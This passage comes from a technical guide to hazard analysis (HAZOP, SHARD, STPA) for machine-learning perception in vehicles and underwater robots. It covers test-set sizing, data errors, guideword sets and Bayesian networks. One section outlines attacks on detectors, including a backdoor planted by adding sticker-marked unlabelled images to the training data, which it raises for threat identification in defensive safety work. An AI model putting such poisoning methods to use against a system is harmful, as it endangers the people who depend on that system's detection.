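
### How many test images a rare group needs

LESS needs a number more than any other guideword, because without one "too few wheelchair users" is a matter of opinion. If the test data contain 40 images of different wheelchair users and the detector finds all 40, it could still miss several percent of wheelchair users in operation.

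If the detector misses a proportion p of wheelchair users, and the images are independent, the probability of no misses in n images is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A detector that misses 7.2% of wheelchair users (p = 7.2%) would have a 5% chance of a perfect result on 40 test cases (n = 40). Even a perfect result therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 7%, with 95% confidence.

To find the number of images for a stricter target, the team sets the formula to 0.05 and solves for n:

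n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a target of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the team needs 299 images without a miss.

| Images with no miss | Miss rate that the test can rule out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For small miss rates, dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same answer. The 1% target requires 299 images if the detector misses none, 473 if it misses one, and 628 if it misses two. The team has to fix the number of images and the permitted misses before the test, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding images until the detector passes.

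The images must show different people. If the 40 images show only four wheelchair users, ten times each, and the detector always gives the same result for the same person, the test has four independent results instead of 40. Four successes rule out only miss rates above 53%.

Ordinary recordings rarely contain enough examples. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, the developers would have to record about 150,000 pedestrians to obtain 299 wheelchair users, so they will probably need to recruit some. Missing every wheelchair user would raise the overall miss rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the developers cannot rely on that rate to detect the problem.

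Testing several rare groups increases the chance that at least one will pass by luck. Suppose a team tests ten groups with 299 images each, and the detector's true miss rate is just over 1% for all of them. Each group has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. With 528 images per group, the 40% falls to about 5%.

The worksheet row for the 40 images could look like this.

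| Field | Entry (illustrative values) |
|---|---|
| Node | Test data |
| Parameter and guideword | Number of wheelchair users, LESS |
| Deviation | The test data contain only 40 wheelchair users |
| Cause | The developers filmed ordinary streets |
| Consequence | The detector could miss almost 7% of wheelchair users and still have a reasonable chance of passing |
| Safeguards | None; the overall miss rate hides the problem |
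| Derived safety requirement | The detector shall find every one of at least 299 different wheelchair users, none of whom appears in the training data |

If the detector fails and the developers add the missed people to the training data, they need new people for the next test. The formula applies only to testing. To find how many training images the detector needs to learn a group, the developers have to add images and test again.

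### Duplicates, backgrounds and missing combinations

MORE can be a harmful deviation in a data set when the extra images are nearly identical, even though developers usually want more data. A pedestrian who waits at a crossing for ten seconds appears in 300 frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, and those frames contain little more information than one. If the developers divide the frames between training and test data at random, the same person ends up in both. Suppose that 30% of the test images closely resemble training images, and that the detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in those and 90% in the rest. The measured detection rate is 92.7%, but the developers should expect 90% on new streets. They can prevent this overestimate by keeping all frames from each recording in either the training data or the test data.

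AS WELL AS prompts the team to look for things that appear alongside a group by accident. If the developers recruited all their wheelchair users outside one hospital, the detector may partly rely on the hospital's entrance to detect them. A test with images from the same entrance would not reveal this reliance.

PART OF applies when the data include every condition but lack some combinations of them. For example, the data may contain wheelchair users, rain and dusk, but no wheelchair user in the rain at dusk. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten conditions with three values each, such as dry, rain and fog for the weather, give 59,049 combinations of all ten.

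Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use a measure called k-projection coverage, which counts combinations of only a few conditions (k) at a time. When k is two, the ten conditions give 405 pairs of values, and each image covers 45 of them. This is practical, but the wheelchair user in the rain at dusk is a combination of three values, so the data could cover every pair and still lack it. Sahu and Carlan also warn that the measure can suggest combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow.

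They applied their method to a stop-sign detector and to a model that finds railway tracks. In both cases the measured performance fell after they enlarged the test data. They take this as a sign that the new images exposed weaknesses. They may well be right, but wrongly labelled or unrealistic images would also lower the score, so someone has to look at the failures.

### Wrong labels and mirrored images

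OTHER THAN covers wrong labels, which limit what a test can show. If 20 of 1,000 pedestrian labels in the test data are on signposts, a perfect detector appears to miss 2% of pedestrians. A team that needs to demonstrate a miss rate of 1% must first correct the labels. Checking every case where the detector and the label disagree will find most of these errors.

A second labeller can help estimate how many pedestrians nobody has marked. Suppose the first labeller marks 950 pedestrians in a sample, the second marks 940, and 900 of these are the same people. The first labeller alone marked 50 people, and the second alone marked 40. If they miss people independently, the number both missed is about 50 × 40 / 900, or roughly two. In practice, both tend to overlook the same dark or half-hidden figures, so the true number is probably higher.

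REVERSE matters because developers often add mirrored copies of images to the training data. A mirrored pedestrian still looks like a pedestrian, so mirroring is an easy way to obtain more examples, but the developers must mirror the label too. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, a box that spans pixels 100 to 200 must move to pixels 800 to 900. If the developers forget to move it, the box in the copy will mark the wrong part of the scene.

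Labels that contain a direction need the same care. If a label gives the direction a pedestrian is walking, and the developers mirror every image without changing the label, each direction appears equally often under both labels and the model can't learn the difference. Mirroring an image of a British street also moves the traffic to the other side of the road. This hardly affects pedestrian detection, but it could mislead a model that predicts where cars will go.

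### Errors in the timing of data

EARLY applies when the training data contain information that would not yet be available in the car. Suppose the developers want to predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road. They remove noise from the recorded positions by replacing each one with the average over the half second before and the half second after. If the pedestrian starts walking at 1.5 metres per second a quarter of a second later, the averaged position has already moved about 5 centimetres towards the road. The model can learn to use this hint and will do very well in tests that use the same averaging. In the car, the later positions do not exist yet, so the hint disappears. The developers should calculate every input from data recorded up to the moment of the prediction.

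LATE often means that two sensors are not synchronised. Suppose the pedestrian distances in the labels come from a lidar whose timestamps differ from the camera's by 100 milliseconds. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, the labelled distance to a stationary pedestrian ahead is wrong by 2 metres, four times Gauerhof and colleagues' tolerance of 50 centimetres. At this speed, an offset of 25 milliseconds would use up the entire tolerance. If the team allocates only 10 centimetres of the tolerance to timing errors, the limit on the offset is 5 milliseconds.

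A constant time offset between sensors is hard to notice because it affects the training and test data equally, so the detector learns the wrong distances and testing doesn't reveal the error. The team can find the offset by driving past a post at a known position at two speeds. If the distance is wrong by half a metre at 5 metres per second and by 2 metres at 20 metres per second, the sensors are 100 milliseconds out of sync. If the error is the same at both speeds, a badly mounted sensor is the more likely cause.

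LATE also covers data that were correct when recorded but no longer match the streets, such as images from before electric scooters became common. The team can set a maximum age for the data or name the changes that should prompt new recordings.

BEFORE and AFTER draw attention to the order of the processing steps. If the developers mirror 10,000 images and then randomly assign 80% of the resulting 20,000 to training, about 80% of the test images have their mirror image in the training data. They should divide the data first and mirror only the training images.

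### Proposals and guidance from safety engineers

Safety standards already expect some analysis of training data. Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks, reports in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) that ISO 21448 describes the need to analyse the training process. That standard covers vehicles that are unsafe even though nothing has broken. Torc adds that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires acceptable data for both training and testing. Sahu and Carlan object that such standards give no practical guidance on how to collect the data.

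Carter, Chan and colleagues proposed one way to fill this gap for aircraft, called data hazard assessment, in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023). Developers of conventional aviation software write detailed low-level requirements and trace each piece of code back to them. This is not possible for a neural network, so Carter and colleagues want evidence about the data to make up for part of the lost traceability.

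The analysis starts from the hazards of the whole aircraft system, the data requirements and the plan for obtaining the data. For each feature and data source, the analysts work out how it could fail, what the model would do as a result and, where possible, how likely this is. They do this before data collection so developers can collect the most safety-critical examples first. Afterwards, they compare the finished data set with the analysis. They can address gaps by adding artificial images or writing a requirement for another part of the system, and they report any remaining gaps to the certification authority.

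Carter and colleagues suggest FMEA for this work, though they accept that other methods may suit it better. FMEA depends on analysts thinking of the failures themselves, which guidewords are meant to help with. The example in the Journal of System Safety article avoids this difficulty by taking its rows from CV-HAZOP, which by then had 1,469 entries. The article presents the method as a proposal for discussion, and the example doesn't test whether the method leads to a safer model.

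The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network based in Britain, publishes *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), which covers data of all kinds, from railway layouts to medical images. It lists properties that data may need and treats the loss of a property as a typical source of hazards, so a team can use each loss as a ready-made deviation. The table pairs some of these properties with the classic guidewords. The pairing and the examples are illustrative.

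| Property | SCSC's meaning, in brief | Guideword | Example in the pedestrian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | NO, PART OF | No wheelchair users in the rain |
| Integrity | The data are correct and unaltered | OTHER THAN | A signpost with the label "pedestrian" |
| Consistency | The data share one view of the world, such as the same units | REVERSE | Left and right swapped in some labels |
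| Timeliness | The data are as up to date as necessary | LATE | No electric scooters |
| Sequencing | The data stay in the necessary order | BEFORE, AFTER | Video frames in the wrong order |
| Traceability | People can link the data to their source | None | Nobody knows who labelled an image |

The last row shows why the list is useful alongside the guidewords. If a team discovers that one labeller misunderstood the rules, it needs to find all of that person's labels, and no classic guideword would have prompted it to check that this was possible. The list also has gaps. A team that checks only whether a position is complete, accurate and up to date could accept one that contains information leaked from the future.

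SCSC (2025) also includes a set of HAZOP guidewords for data. The 2022 edition of the guidance extended the set with the guideword INSUFFICIENT and a "Goldilocks" property, meaning that the amount of data is neither too large nor too small. Both were meant for problems with messages between systems, but INSUFFICIENT is also useful for data sets. Suppose the developers planned to test 40 wheelchair users and did so. Using LESS, the team finds no deviation, because the number matches the plan. INSUFFICIENT prompts them to ask whether 40 was enough in the first place, and it is too few for a miss rate of 1%.

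## The five guidewords proposed for machine learning

In 2022, Qi and colleagues proposed five additional guidewords for machine learning: WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED and INCAPABLE. They expected most of the classic guidewords to work for learned components, but thought the classic set might miss some deviations. The new guidewords are part of HILLS, which applies HAZOP separately to the whole system, model development and the inside of the model, and then tries to link the results.

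### The underwater docking case

The case comes from the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE*, a project to develop a safety argument for underwater vehicles that use deep learning. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded it from 2020 to 2022. In the docking task, a user gives a command and the vehicle starts looking for its dock. Software prepares the camera images and passes them to YOLO, which detects and locates objects. The vehicle then plans a path to the dock.

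At the system level, HILLS is much like an ordinary HAZOP. One deviation is NO action. If the vehicle does nothing, the current pushes it around, and its erratic path may take it into an unsafe area. One cause is a brief loss of camera data. Qi and colleagues suggest three mitigations: a second guidance system that uses sound, a route planned in advance, and keeping the maximum safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain.

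They also suggest that a hazard found under several nodes may occur more often and so deserve priority. Row counts are a poor guide to this because some rows are near-duplicates. The erratic path appears in four of the paper's seven system-level rows, but three of those share the same deviation and cause and differ only in the mitigation.

HILLS has three nodes at the system level, six in the machine-learning lifecycle and two inside the model. It has no node for path planning because the paper covers only perception. The lack of a testing node is a bigger gap. A team that used the list unchanged would examine how people collected and labelled the images, but have no row for test images that closely resemble the training images. Qi and colleagues expect users to adapt the structure to their own system, and a testing node should be one of the first additions.

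### New meanings for MORE, LESS and PART OF

At the lifecycle level, Qi and colleagues keep three classic guidewords but give them new meanings.

| Guideword | Original meaning, according to Qi and colleagues | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | "Too much additive volume added" | "A large amount of data" |
| LESS | "Too little additive volume added" | "A less amount of data" |
| PART OF | "Qualitative modification" | "Incomplete definition or setting" |

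The original meanings of MORE and LESS in this table are examples from a chemical process. In the IEC standard, the two guidewords mean any quantitative increase or decrease, which already includes changes in the amount of data. The new meanings are narrower, and "a large amount of data" leaves unclear how much is too much.

The narrower meanings also exclude settings. One worksheet row concerns the learning rate, the hyperparameter that determines how far each training step shifts the weights. If it is too large, some units in the network may output zero for every input and stop learning. Qi and colleagues record this as "wrong extracting" of features. With the standard's meanings, an analyst could identify this problem by applying MORE to the learning rate. Applying LESS would identify another problem, that training ends before the model has learned enough.

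### The five definitions

Qi and colleagues define the new guidewords for the lifecycle level and the inside of the model.

| Guideword | Definition |
|---|---|
| WRONG | "Wrong setting or data value" |
| INVALID | An invalid value or flow of data, "possibly conflicting with other components" |
| INCOMPLETE | "Incomplete data value" |
| PERTURBED | External attackers perturbed the data |
| INCAPABLE | "Part of data can not be labeled" |

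The definitions of WRONG, INVALID and INCOMPLETE each repeat the guideword, so two analysts could easily disagree about which one to use. The team can separate WRONG from INVALID by asking whether the software could detect the error without knowing the true value. If YOLO reports that the dock is minus 3 metres away, the value is invalid. If it reports 8 metres when the real distance is 5, the value is wrong.

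The next table gives a worksheet row for each guideword. The rows for INVALID and INCOMPLETE are illustrative, and the others condense rows from the paper.

| Guideword | Node and deviation | Latent hazard or threat | Cause | Mitigation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRONG | Labelling: wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person makes a labelling mistake | Check the labels against the ground truth | Qi and colleagues |
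| INVALID | Data preprocessing: pixel values are on the wrong scale | The model receives images unlike those it learned from | A software update changed the scale | Reject images with values outside the permitted range | Illustrative |
| INCOMPLETE | Labelling: a box has no left edge | The model learns the wrong position for the dock | The labelling program did not save one coordinate | Reject any box without four coordinates | Illustrative |
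| PERTURBED | Data collection: "attacked" | Data poisoning | Someone contaminated the data | Check where the data came from | Qi and colleagues |
| INCAPABLE | Labelling: "incapable label" | Low prediction accuracy | The data are incomplete | Check the labels against the ground truth | Qi and colleagues |

For the INVALID row, suppose the model was trained on images with brightness values between 0 and 1, but the updated software sends values between 0 and 255. A pixel with a value of 3 is almost black on the new scale but three times the highest value in the training data. A range check would reject nearly every image, so the developers would notice the fault at once.

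The fault in the INCOMPLETE row can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels wide and the dock spans pixels 600 to 700, so the centre of its box is at pixel 650, right of the middle. If the left edge is missing and the training program replaces it with zero, the box spans pixels 0 to 700 and its centre moves to pixel 350, left of the middle. A model trained on many such boxes could steer the vehicle to the wrong side.

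For WRONG and INCAPABLE, the paper lists a second mitigation, keeping the classifier's reliability on critical objects above a value X. This is a target, and meeting it requires some other action. Developers can check whether they have met it only if the test labels are correct.

### Which guidewords the worksheets use

Qi and colleagues print 27 worksheet rows when each mitigation for the same deviation and cause counts as a separate row. This is how often each guideword appears.

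| Guideword | System | Lifecycle | Inside the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRONG | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| NO | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| "Attacked" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| PART OF | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| INCAPABLE | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Imprecise" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only WRONG and INCAPABLE of the five new guidewords appear by name. PERTURBED is missing because, as Qi and colleagues explain, they record "perturbed dataset" as "attack". They also use "imprecise", without defining it, for a model that extracts features poorly because it has too few layers. The redefined MORE and LESS do not appear. The rows are the same in the preprint and the published workshop paper. They are extracts from a larger analysis, and the paper refers readers to the project's online repository for the rest, so the missing guidewords may appear there.

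Some of the printed rows that use WRONG would suit INVALID, whose definition mentions conflicts with other components. At the system level, a data value is wrong because of an "information conflict/lag". In the lifecycle, the vehicle's estimated position is wrong because the hardware and the learned model do not match. If the people who defined the two guidewords did not separate them consistently, another team will probably find it difficult too.

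### Overlaps with the classic guidewords

WRONG resembles OTHER THAN, the classic guideword for complete substitution. A signpost mislabelled as "dock" fits either. But Qi and colleagues also use WRONG for a learning rate that is too large, an inaccurate position and an out-of-date value. In the classic set, these would be divided among MORE, LESS, OTHER THAN and LATE.

A broad guideword makes it easy to classify a known problem but gives the team less help in finding new ones. The team is already looking for what could be wrong, so "wrong distance" adds little, whereas MORE distance and LESS distance each suggest a specific error.

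INCOMPLETE overlaps with PART OF, which Qi and colleagues redefine as "incomplete definition or setting". By their definitions, INCOMPLETE applies to data values and PART OF to definitions and settings, but their worksheets do not keep to this division. For example, one row uses PART OF for unfinished data cleaning, which leaves values in the wrong range. A team could use PART OF for both and name the incomplete item in the parameter, as in PART OF label or PART OF settings.

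Qi and colleagues did not repeat the docking study with only the classic guidewords, so the case does not show how many faults a team would have missed without the new ones. A team could have found most of the faults printed in the paper with the classic guidewords. OTHER THAN would prompt a team to consider wrong labels, and NO covers the loss of position. The clearest gain came from adding nodes for labelling and settings.

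### Attacks as deviations

HILLS also covers security. Qi and colleagues put deliberate attacks in the same column as latent hazards but call them threats. They consider three kinds of attack on a learned model. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes the model react to a secret signal, called a trigger. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input while the system is running so the model misjudges it.

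Their row for backdoors is under model deployment and gives the cause as a disturbance in the input. That describes the trigger, but an attacker usually plants the backdoor earlier, during training. Suppose someone adds 50 images of docks with a small yellow sticker to a training set of 10,000 and leaves the docks unlabeled. The model may learn to ignore any dock with a yellow sticker. Ordinary test images contain no such stickers, so the model still does well in tests. To find this threat, the team needs a row under data collection that covers who can add or change images.

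The suggested mitigation for evasion attacks is defensive distillation, in which a model learns from the confidence scores of an earlier one. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017 that stronger attacks could defeat this defence, so a team should not treat the mitigations in the worksheets as approved remedies.

An attack is also a cause, and a deviation is the change that results. An attacker could block the camera's signal (NO), delay it (LATE) or change the labels (OTHER THAN). The word "attacked" does not suggest any of these. The team would find more threats by asking, for each deviation, whether somebody could cause it on purpose. This question also matters for backup systems, because a camera and a sonar may rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker can choose to disable both.

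PERTURBED covers only changes made by external attackers, so it leaves out silt, bubbles, flickering sunlight and a scratched lens. An underwater vehicle will meet these far more often than it meets an attacker. In the closest printed row, PART OF describes corrupted sensor data, and the recommendation is a camera that copes with the environment. Molloy and McDermid, by contrast, chose their guidewords partly to cover how the environment affects perception.

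Natural noise and an attack can have very different effects even if both change an image by the same amount. Suppose one in a million small changes makes YOLO miss the dock. If the vehicle takes 6,000 images during a docking and noise changes each one at random, the probability of at least one miss is about 0.6%. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for the harmful changes and make YOLO miss the dock in image after image.

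Murky water causes large changes in the data that last for most of the approach. A model that resists small, carefully chosen changes may still fail in murky water, so the developers have to test for each kind of change separately. The simplest revision is to let PERTURBED mean any unwanted change to the data, and to give attackers and natural conditions separate rows.

### Data that nobody can label

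Qi and colleagues define INCAPABLE as data that people cannot label. The name suggests something much broader, that the component cannot do its task, for example because the dock is too small in the image. A team that relies on the name alone could therefore record quite different problems under it.

The narrow meaning describes a real problem that the classic guidewords don't clearly distinguish. NO label could mean that nobody tried to label the image, in which case the remedy is to label it. It could also mean that the water is too murky for labellers to tell whether the dock is there, in which case more labelling will not help. Qi and colleagues list checking the labels as a mitigation, but here there is no correct label to check against.

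Developers may leave out such images, which inflates the test results. Suppose 20% of the images that show a dock are too murky to label, and the detector finds the dock in 95% of the clear images and 40% of the murky ones. A test on only the clear images gives a detection rate of 95%, but the rate for all the images is 84% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%).

The developers need another way to establish where the dock is in each image. If they know its physical position and track the vehicle with acoustic beacons, they can calculate where it should appear, even when nobody can see it. A derived safety requirement could set a minimum number of murky images, labelled in this way, for testing the detector. If the sensors cannot provide an accurate position either, the designers could require the vehicle to stop docking when visibility falls below a limit.

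### Linking the three levels

When each level has its own worksheet, the team has to connect a labelling mistake in one to a collision in another. Qi and colleagues use the guidewords as the starting point.

They assume that deviations with the same guideword are connected. For example, NO action appears at the system level and NO localisation in the lifecycle, so the team should consider whether one causes the other. They also connect a guideword with any guideword it includes. NO includes PART OF, so NO action may be connected with images that lack part of their label definitions. They connect guidewords with similar meanings too, such as INVALID and "incompatible", another word they do not define.

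Qi and colleagues state that, when two levels share a guideword, the higher-level deviation may be the main reason for the lower-level latent hazard. This direction is confusing. Their example makes more sense the other way round, because a vehicle that doesn't know its position may take no action. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that they added the lower levels because lifecycle problems can cause system hazards.

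Qi and colleagues accept that choosing guidewords is subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause. They call their approach an ideal case because it works only if everyone uses the same guidewords, and they leave other cases to future work.

Identical guidewords would not solve the problem, however. Pairing the 27 printed rows across levels gives 224 possible pairs, of which 61 share a guideword, 52 of them WRONG. One of the 61 links a hardware breakdown that interrupts communication to a poorly chosen neural network layer, though nothing suggests that either causes the other. Matching by guideword also misses real connections. For example, wrong labels (WRONG) can teach YOLO to overlook the dock, so that the vehicle takes no action (NO).

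Matching consequences with causes is more reliable than matching guidewords. If the labelling row gives "YOLO misses the dock" as its consequence, the team should look for the same event among the causes at the system level and add it if it's missing. This is more work, but the team has to explain how one event leads to the next, as it would when building a fault tree.

### The Bayesian network

Qi and colleagues also sketch a way to assign probabilities to the connections with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows join variables, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. An analyst who learns the state of one variable can use the network to update the probabilities of the others.

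A small example with two variables shows how this works. Let W mean that a data set contains many wrong labels, and L that the model's accuracy is below its target. The arrow runs from W to L. Suppose W has a probability of 10%. L has a probability of 50% if the labels are wrong and 5% if they are not. The overall probability of low accuracy is

P(L) = 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095.

If a test then reveals low accuracy, the probability that the labels are wrong is

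P(W | L) = 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.095 = 53%.

Before the test, the probability of wrong labels was 10%, so checking the labels has become much more worthwhile. If the accuracy meets its target, that probability falls only to 5.5%, because the model has a 50% chance of meeting its target even with wrong labels.

The team can also use the network to estimate how much a mitigation would help. If a second labeller checks the data and reduces the probability of wrong labels from 10% to 2%, the probability of low accuracy falls from 9.5% to 5.9%. Even perfect labels would leave that probability at 5%, so the team also has to look for other causes.

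The results depend heavily on the estimates. If the probability of low accuracy with correct labels is 10% instead of 5%, the probability of wrong labels given low accuracy is only 36%. An expert could hardly tell 5% from 10% by judgement. The developers would have to get the estimates from past projects, or from experiments in which they add wrong labels on purpose and retrain the model.

Adding a second cause makes the network more useful. Suppose there is also a 10% chance, independent of the labels, that the learning rate is too large. The table gives the probability of low accuracy in each case. The values average to the 5% and 50% used above.

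| | Suitable learning rate | Learning rate too large |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 2% | 32% |
| Wrong labels | 48% | 68% |

After a test reveals low accuracy, the probability of wrong labels is 53%. If the developers then find that the learning rate is too large, the probability of wrong labels falls to 19%, because they have another explanation for the low accuracy. If they rule out the learning rate, the probability rises to 73%. They can use these figures to decide what to check next.

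Qi and colleagues instead draw arrows from a threat to its causes and then to the mitigations, and the threat's probability may be set to 100% if no arrow leads to it. Such a network can estimate which cause is likely given that the threat has occurred, but not how likely the threat is or how much a mitigation would reduce that likelihood.

Setting the threat to 100% also makes its causes independent of each other, because two variables in a Bayesian network that are connected only through a common parent become independent once the parent's state is known. In the example, the probability of wrong labels would stay at 53% whatever the developers learned about the learning rate. Qi and colleagues note that the two causes influence each other only if the threat has not been observed. A team should therefore draw the arrows from causes to effects, and from each mitigation to whatever it makes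 less likely.

The published network is only a fragment with illustrative probabilities. It covers only the lifecycle and the inside of the model, because Qi and colleagues find the more abstract system-level concepts hard to represent as variables. They describe its practical use in HILLS as an open challenge.

### Later use of the five guidewords

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies the guidewords to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a control problem. STPA analysts look for unsafe control actions rather than deviations. A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard when the system omits it, performs it, performs it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. The new version, DeepSTPA, places WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE and PERTURBED under actions that are unsafe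 when the system performs them. It omits INCAPABLE, and the paper does not explain why.

The examples include wrong labels, a wrong hyperparameter setting and data perturbed by external attackers, so PERTURBED still leaves out natural noise. Another example is an "incomplete setting of the hyperparameters", which would have been PART OF under the 2022 definitions because INCOMPLETE was only for data values. The two guidewords were therefore no longer kept separate by 2023.

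YOLO's overlap threshold is another example of why MORE and LESS are useful for settings. YOLO often draws several boxes around one object, and a later step removes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than the threshold. Qi and colleagues note that a threshold that is too high leaves duplicate boxes, and they suggest a validated value, typically 0.5. They call the unsafe choice "unreasonable" and consider only thresholds that are too high. LESS would prompt a team to also consider a threshold that is too low, which removes the box around a second pipe because it overlaps the box around the first. The vehicle might then avoid the first pipe and hit the second.

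The 2023 paper surveyed 29 studies that applied STPA to systems of this kind and found that only two modelled the development process. This gives some support for adding lifecycle nodes, so that the analysis covers development as well as operation, but it doesn't show which guidewords to apply to those nodes. The same Liverpool group produced both HILLS and DeepSTPA, so the later paper provides little evidence on whether engineers elsewhere would interpret the guidewords the same way.

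## Choosing a set of guidewords

A team has to choose its guidewords before the examination begins, and the best choice depends mainly on the node. Besides the classic set and the five machine-learning guidewords, other sets suit the messages between software components, or the decisions and movements of a driverless vehicle.

### SHARD

Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) is a variant of HAZOP for computer systems that dates from the 1990s. Pumfrey (1999) wrote in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* that rising expectations of safety-critical systems were challenging existing ways of designing and assessing them. A SHARD team uses only five guidewords as it follows information from the sensors, through the software, to the actuators and displays.

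*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five guidewords for MammoBot, a two-armed research robot. MammoBot supports patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when radiation prevents staff from holding them.

| Guideword | Original meaning, in brief | Example for a support robot |
|---|---|---|
| OMISSION | The service never happens | The robot does not detect a request for help |
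| COMMISSION | The service happens when nobody requires it | The robot moves without a command |
| EARLY | The service happens sooner than intended | The robot starts before the patient is ready |
| LATE | The service happens later than intended | Support arrives after a delay |
| VALUE | The information has the wrong value | The robot applies too much force |

EARLY and LATE cover both clock time and the order of events, so they replace four classic guidewords. VALUE replaces several more, including MORE, LESS and REVERSE. These guidewords are enough for a simple signal such as a speed, but VALUE is unlikely to prompt a team studying a list of objects to consider a missing trailer or a reversed velocity.

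The team also has to define the service. If the detector's service is to report each pedestrian, a missed pedestrian is an OMISSION. If its service is to send a list of objects ten times a second, a list that arrives on time but leaves out a pedestrian has an error of VALUE. The team should record its definition in the node's design intent.

Stefanakos and colleagues found that many of MammoBot's hazards came from premature actions, mismatched timing and misunderstandings of the system's state, even when no component was broken. They used SHARD together with STPA, so the result doesn't show how much SHARD's five guidewords contributed. But it suggests that a set of guidewords for robots working with people needs words for timing.

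### Separate words for perception, planning and action

Hawkins describes a set of guidewords with different words for each of three activities of a driverless vehicle. He credits the set to a 2016 conference paper by Bagschik, Reschka, Stolte and Maurer about an unmanned protective vehicle.

| Activity | Guidewords |
|---|---|
| Perception | NO, NON-EXISTENT, ERRONEOUS, TOO LARGE, TOO SMALL |
| Planning | NOT RELEVANT, RELEVANT (OBJECT) NOT, CONFLICTING, PHYSICALLY NOT POSSIBLE |
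| Action | ABSENT, WRONG, UNATTENDED, TOO LARGE, TOO SMALL |

UNATTENDED is probably a slip for "unintended". The planning words are the most useful addition, because they suggest bad decisions that a car can make even when its world model is correct. If the function selects the object that the car should respond to, NOT RELEVANT suggests braking for a lorry in the next lane, and RELEVANT OBJECT NOT suggests ignoring the car in front. PHYSICALLY NOT POSSIBLE suggests a path that the car cannot follow. For example, taking a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 15 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually provide.

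None of the three groups has a word for timing. A brake command of the right strength that comes a second late would have to go under WRONG, and a team might not think of it. Hawkins presents the set as guidance and tells teams to create other words where necessary, and EARLY and LATE should be the first additions.

The lane-centring study with 24 component functions, which Hawkins also describes, used another list: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested and locked function. "Locked function" suggests a frozen output, such as a detector that may keep sending its last list of objects on time. The entries were once correct, but the distances become less accurate as the car moves.

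### Hazard contribution modes

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies a hazardous output by whether it was accurate and whether the developers expected it, without using guidewords. An accurate output is close to a reference, which may be the ground truth or the action that earns the highest reward in training. An expected output is consistent with what the developers saw when they validated the model.

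| Mode | Example, condensed from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance from lane markings that roadworks have replaced |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors that the developers did not allow for make the lane edge seem too far away |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone meets an aircraft head-on and banks left, as its training rewarded, but the rules require both to bank right |
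| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

Guidewords can miss the two accurate modes, because an output that matches the written intent is not a deviation and so produces no row in the worksheet. For example, if the intent is to report the distance to the nearest lane marking, and the nearest marking is an old one, a component that reports the distance to it has not deviated, even if the car then follows it. The team should therefore also ask, for every node, whether the component could cause harm by doing exactly what its developers specified or rewarded.

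Smith and colleagues also separate the limit for accuracy from the limit for safety. For example, developers might call a lane distance accurate if it is within 10 centimetres of the true value, even though in a narrow lane an overestimate of more than 5 centimetres lets a wheel cross the line. A team that used the developers' accuracy target as its tolerance would then miss an unsafe overestimate of 8 centimetres but record a safe underestimate of 20 centimetres.

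The word "unexpected" is less useful as a prompt, because nobody can list what they do not expect. It helps more in choosing a remedy. Smith and colleagues think that developers can largely prevent the expected modes through better data, training and testing, and that handling the unexpected modes depends more on monitoring during operation and on backup components. They offer the modes as a guide to thinking, without claiming the list is complete, and illustrate them with short examples instead of a full case study.

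### Six failures compared

The next table applies each set to six failures. Brackets mark a word that a team could record the failure under but that probably would not prompt anyone to think of it. The judgements are illustrative and assume the team applies each set to the node where the failure begins. The column for Qi and colleagues covers only their five new words.

| Failure | Molloy and McDermid | Qi and colleagues | SHARD | York words | Contribution modes |
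|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a pedestrian | NO | (WRONG) | OMISSION | NO | Unexpected with error |
| The reported class keeps changing | INTERMITTENT | (WRONG) | (VALUE) | (ERRONEOUS) | (With error) |
| Training labels give the wrong class | OTHER THAN | WRONG | VALUE | (ERRONEOUS) | (With error) |
| An attacker poisons the training data | (OTHER THAN) | PERTURBED | (VALUE) | (ERRONEOUS) | (With error) |
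| The score is too high on an unfamiliar input | (MORE) | (WRONG) | (VALUE) | (TOO LARGE) | (Unexpected with error) |
| The model takes too long to produce its output | LATE | (WRONG) | LATE | None | None |

Molloy and McDermid's set directly prompts analysts to consider four of the six failures, more than any other set. Only PERTURBED points them to the poisoned data. No set points them directly to the overconfident score, although "unexpected" suggests unfamiliar inputs.

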